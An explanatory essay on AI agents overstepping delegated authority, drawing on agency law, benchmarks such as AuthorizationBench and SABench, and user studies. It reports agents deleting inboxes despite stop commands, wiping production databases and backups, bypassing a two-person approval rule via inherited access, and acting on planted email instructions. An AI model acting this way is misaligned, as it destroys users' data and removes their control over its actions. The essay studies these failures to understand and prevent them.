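| Check how large each folder is | Yes | No | Yes, as a step in the job |
| Buy cloud storage on the saved card | Yes | No | No |
| Delete another person's photos because the user says so | Yes | Yes | No, unless their owner agrees |

Software makers often call an access setting a "permission", which makes what an agent can do look like what it is authorised to do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with AI agents. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. It broke no access rule, but the user had agreed to changes in only one project.

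### Acts that come with the job

Lawyers have long had to decide which unmentioned acts a task covers. Agency law governs people who act for someone else (the principal), as a company's buyer or an estate agent does. According to the American Law Institute's summary of this US law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), agents have authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". "Incidental" here means that an act goes along with the task, not that it is unimportant.

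An agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent's authority depends on how a reasonable person in its position would interpret the principal, given the circumstances.

Suppose a gallery owner asks an employee to collect a painting from another city. The employee may hire a van, pay tolls and buy packing material, but may not sell the painting on the way back to someone who offers twice its price. Selling is not a step in collecting, even though the gallery exists to sell paintings and the owner might be delighted. An instruction can also narrow the authority that comes with the job. If the owner says "go by train", the employee may not hire a van just because it is more convenient. The authority ends when the owner withdraws it.

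Agency law also protects outsiders, so an agent who oversteps can still bind the principal. If the owner's conduct leads a framer to reasonably believe that the employee may order frames, the owner may have to pay for an order the owner never authorised.

The weak point in this rule is the word "objectives", because an agent can describe a principal's objective, like the purpose of a rule, so generally that almost anything serves it. If the laptop user's objective is to have 20 GB free before a flight, buying storage goes beyond it, but if the objective is never to run out of space, a subscription seems sensible. Asking what a reasonable person would have understood limits this, but an AI agent has to apply that test before it acts, as it does with the implied terms of a contract. The Restatement also treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so its rules apply to AI agents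 only by analogy.

### Information found on the way

AI agents read emails, web pages and error messages as text, in much the same form as the user's request. Some of that text contains instructions, which an agent may mistake for the user's. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a simple rule for phone agents: information found during a task may fill in a missing detail, but it does not authorise an additional operation.

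In one example, a user asks an agent to find the address of a hotel reservation and add it to a calendar event. The agent may take the address from the booking confirmation, because the user left that detail open. If the same email tells the agent to forward the itinerary to an outside address, it must not do so. The rule also limits delegation to other people. "Do what Ella tells you" does not cover a transfer to Ella's account, although the user could explicitly authorise one up to a stated amount.

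That last default is stricter than agency law, under which a principal can let someone else give the orders. It is sensible for software because an agent may be unable to tell whether a message comes from Ella, and a transfer is hard to reverse.

The two rules are consistent if the agent treats an instruction it finds as a claim about the world. Suppose an error message on the laptop reads "close the mail program to delete this cache". The agent may close the program because that is a small step towards freeing space, as it would have been if the agent had worked it out alone. If the message instead read "send the disk's contents to this support address", the agent would have no reason to comply, because that would not help to free space.

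Zhang, Li and Chen built this distinction into a small model that checks each action before the phone agent takes it. The checker keeps notes on what the user has authorised, and separate notes on instructions and actions that the user has not authorised. They tested it on 35 pairs of cases in which the agent took the same action, once with the user's authority and once without. A version with full notes blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the authorised one in 22 pairs, compared with 7 for a version without the notes on authorisation. It is seldom possible to tell from the action alone whether the user has permitted it, and even with full notes the checker got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

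### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authority. Each of the 286 tasks in its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has a contract with three parts: the principal's instruction, criteria for completing the task, and a list of unauthorised actions. The agent receives the instruction but not the list. After each run, a language model judges separately whether the agent met at least one criterion and whether it took any action on the list.

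In one task, a user wants to know why some code fails to compile and lets the agent consult a forum. One agent completed the task by reporting the correct fix, but it had exceeded its authority by first using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers based 44 tasks on documented cases of overstepping and varied these to make 242 more. Each task puts some pressure on the agent. The instruction may be vague, an urgent item may sit next to the ones the agent should handle, or the authorised route may take more steps than a shortcut. Nothing blocks the unauthorised actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. It can also contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses permission for anything on the list but never volunteers a warning.

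Four models attempted each of the 286 tasks at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. It was almost the same in completed runs (19.1%) and unfinished ones (19.7%).

Raising reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the overall rate (19.3% to 19.1%). But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

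The benchmark includes 91 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the unauthorised action directly harms safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action did such harm and in 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 87 pairs compare an attacker's planted instructions with ordinary pressures. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with planted instructions and in 23.5% with ordinary pressures. Developers may have trained models to distrust planted commands without teaching them much about vague requests and tempting shortcuts.

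An agent given the same job repeatedly is more likely to fail or overstep at least once than an agent given it once. On 30 tasks that every configuration attempted three times, agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in 63.6% of cases.

None of these figures shows how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers started from known failures. The list of unauthorised actions also covers only what went wrong in the original case, so the judge can miss other oversteps. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 runs. In one disputed run, the user had asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and it also included the venue, city and ticket tier. The annotator counted these additions as unauthorised, but the judge did not. Under the Restatement's test, the city might well be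 incidental to telling a booking agent about a show, but the ticket tier is harder to justify.

### Does asking prevent overstepping?

In about a third of the runs, agents consulted the simulated user before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task type.

This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign which agents would ask. An agent that notices a limit may both ask about it and respect it, so noticing could explain the correlation. Some tasks may also make the limit easier to see and the question easier to think of. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, the first question came after the first unauthorised action, so asking could not have prevented that action.

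Asking might also work less well in practice, because the simulated user was always available and always refused the actions on the list. Real users can be asleep, distracted or persuaded to agree. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that always asked would still overstep in about one run in seven.

### Counting every extra change

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* relies on lists of forbidden actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists permitted changes in SABench, a set of 201 tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task's list covers the changes the user has authorised and some routine bookkeeping, and a program counts any other successful change as a violation.

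| | AuthorizationBench | SABench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6,864 | 2,211 |
| What counts as overstepping | An action on a list of forbidden ones | A change missing from a list of permitted ones |
| Likely error | Misses oversteps that nobody listed | Counts some steps that reasonably go with the job |
| Runs with an overstep | 19.2% | 15.2% |

In one SABench task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket. The benchmark counts this comment as unauthorised. In an office where whoever answers the customer normally updates the ticket, agency law might treat the comment as part of the job. The paper presents its limits on what the agent may do as defaults that others can inspect, not as the only correct ones.

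Violations were much more common when the request was ambiguous. In 45 of the tasks, the request fits more than one object, as when a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and Alice has sent two with that subject. The system prompt instructed the models to ask instead of guessing, and asking was the only acceptable response. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs, while the violation rate on clear tasks was 8.4%. The ambiguous tasks made up less than a quarter of the benchmark but accounted for more than half of the violations.

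Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. That figure is inflated because the ambiguous tasks have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as a success. On the clear tasks alone, it is 4.1%. Models with similar success rates made unauthorised changes at very different rates. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Developers have since released newer versions of many of the models tested.

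Agents also overstepped about twice as often when the object they had to change was linked to others, such as a meeting in a recurring series or a customer's email with a matching ticket. Permission to move one meeting doesn't extend to the whole series, but the software often makes both changes equally easy.

### What users report

Benchmarks count only the oversteps that researchers thought of, so users' accounts are a useful check. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. They sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups.

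Failures over the limits of an agent's autonomy made up 15.7% of the reports. The agent did work outside the task in 7.5% of all reports, took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%, and asked for approval needlessly in 1.2%. Each of these failures was less common than ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) or running on without making progress (15.4%).

Reddit posts are better evidence of which failures exist than of how common they are. When Mittal's team showed 73 experienced users scenarios based on the posts, the categories most of them recognised were not the ones most common in the posts. The users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. Users may therefore under-report overstepping, because someone who checks only the finished work can miss an extra file, email or purchase.

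Wang and colleagues instead used two public registers of AI incidents, and found that in 261 of 695 cases an agent had gone beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Their broad definition includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she had asked for a more professional headshot. The tool broke no access rule, but the student had not authorised those changes, just as the journalist had not authorised the eggs.

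### Stated, implied or enforced

A principal can state a limit, leave it implied, or have software enforce it. Two incidents from 2026 show how stated and implied limits fail when nothing enforces them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real inbox. It was supposed to suggest deletions, and she had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm limited what the agent had permission to do, but nothing enforced that limit, because the agent was able to delete messages without confirmation. Her commands to stop should have ended any authority it still had, so the later deletions breached a second stated limit.

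In the PocketOS case, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the company's production database, the live copy that its service depends on, along with the backups. The lost constraint was a side constraint that any programming job implies, whatever else the instructions contain: the company's data must survive. It was not technically enforced, since the agent had enough access to delete both the database and the backups. Wang and colleagues report that the deletion took roughly nine seconds. The inbox owner had time to object, but at PocketOS only a technical block on the deletion, or a backup that the agent could not reach, would have helped.

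Stating the constraint might not have saved the database. In July 2025 a company founder had explicitly forbidden a coding agent from Replit, a programming platform, to make any changes, but it deleted his production database. Formal procedures can also have gaps. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the requirement. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

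### Limits that users write themselves

If instructions are too weak and engineers cannot foresee every user's wishes, users could set enforceable limits of their own. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned tasks required. The other seven went beyond the tasks, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

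One group approved or refused every action. Another group used a language model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. People in the last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
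| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from people who approved each action is statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review is less certain. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until an action came up. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for reading private information. That rule would have blocked every such action without blocking anything the tasks required, but participants could not have known this when they wrote their rules.

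The 133 approvals may not all have been mistakes. Yan measures overreach against the assigned tasks, but a principal who says yes widens the authorisation scope. Participants' rules led the agent to ask 31 of them whether it could call the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 agreed, perhaps because they found the call useful. Other approvals look less considered. In 56 cases, participants were asked during the day about an action to which they had earlier answered "never", and in 24 of these they approved it. Participants may also have been more relaxed because no real money or messages were at stake.

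The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved nearly half of them, so the errors in that group came from users' decisions rather than from a failure to detect the actions. Users who set their own rules saw fewer requests about these actions but approved a larger share. The experiment cannot show why, because those users saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask".

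Professionals also find approval tiring. Salerno and colleagues used their interviews to design a survey of 107 practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. According to a figure the paper cites, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

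About two-thirds of the practitioners were less likely to approve a request that did not match the task, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

A refusal can be as unclear as an approval. While debugging, one interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. An agent should look for a safer method if the user objected only to one risky command, but doing so defeats the refusal if the user objected to the result. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users specify which they mean, for example by distinguishing "do not read my passwords file" from "do nothing that needs my password". Until software offers that choice, the agency-law test suggests that an agent should consider what the person was trying to prevent, and check with them if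 it cannot tell.

### Is harmless overstepping wrong?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* opens with Emily, an invented user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were promotions, so she has lost nothing she wanted.

A consequentialist would struggle to say what the agent did wrong. It saved Emily some clicks and made the same choices she would have. Limits on permission exist to prevent harm, so a breach that harms nobody seems to matter little. Treating it as a failure could also produce agents that ask permission for every trivial step.

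Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, that an agent that exceeds the scope of its delegation has failed, whatever the outcome. They say overstepping erodes the user's control and trust, and that users may have to answer for what their agents do. Mittal and colleagues cite Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regret an agent's overstepping even when they rate the result a success. The checker in *MobileGrail* likewise counts the unauthorised deletion of a photo as a violation even if the user can restore it from the bin.

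But lost trust and regret are themselves consequences. If they were the only reasons not to overstep, an overstep that Emily never discovered would be acceptable. On a view based purely on authority, the agent wronged Emily by making a decision about her emails that was hers to make, just as someone who borrows a car without asking wrongs its owner even if they return it clean and with a full tank.

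Someone who judges by consequences can still condemn what Emily's agent did for the risk it took rather than the result. Suppose the agent deletes 40 emails on its own judgement, and each has a 2% chance of being one she needs. The chance of losing at least one she needs is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, so a good outcome on one occasion is mostly luck. Rawls's point about promising also applies, because people can value the practice of delegation for its results without letting each agent decide when to depart from it.

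The paired tasks in AuthorizationBench support this argument. An agent that overstepped only when it was safe would overstep much less often in the harmful versions. Most models showed no clear difference between the two versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped less often in the harmful versions, but still did so in 17.9% of those runs. Harmless overstepping is therefore a useful warning even to someone who cares only about harm.

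The two views still disagree about cases with almost no risk. One of Zhang's examples is an agent that adds a reaction to the user's own proposed code change without being asked. This doesn't matter if we judge it by its consequences, but it is a tiny wrong if we judge it by authority. People who judge by authority can still treat it as far less serious than selling the user's house without permission. The difference affects how a developer scores agents. Counting every overstep equally would teach an agent to be as cautious about adding a reaction as about making a bank transfer, while counting only harm would miss an agent that reads private messages and does nothing with them. A developer can avoid both problems by recording every overstep and weighting each by what it put at risk, including the user's privacy and control.

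Principals can also approve an act afterwards. Agency law calls this ratification, and it generally gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Emily could ratify the deletions, but the choice is hers, so the agent cannot count on it. Under the Restatement, ratification does not bind a principal who did not realise they were missing material facts. An agent that has overstepped therefore has to tell the user exactly what it did, even if nothing was lost.
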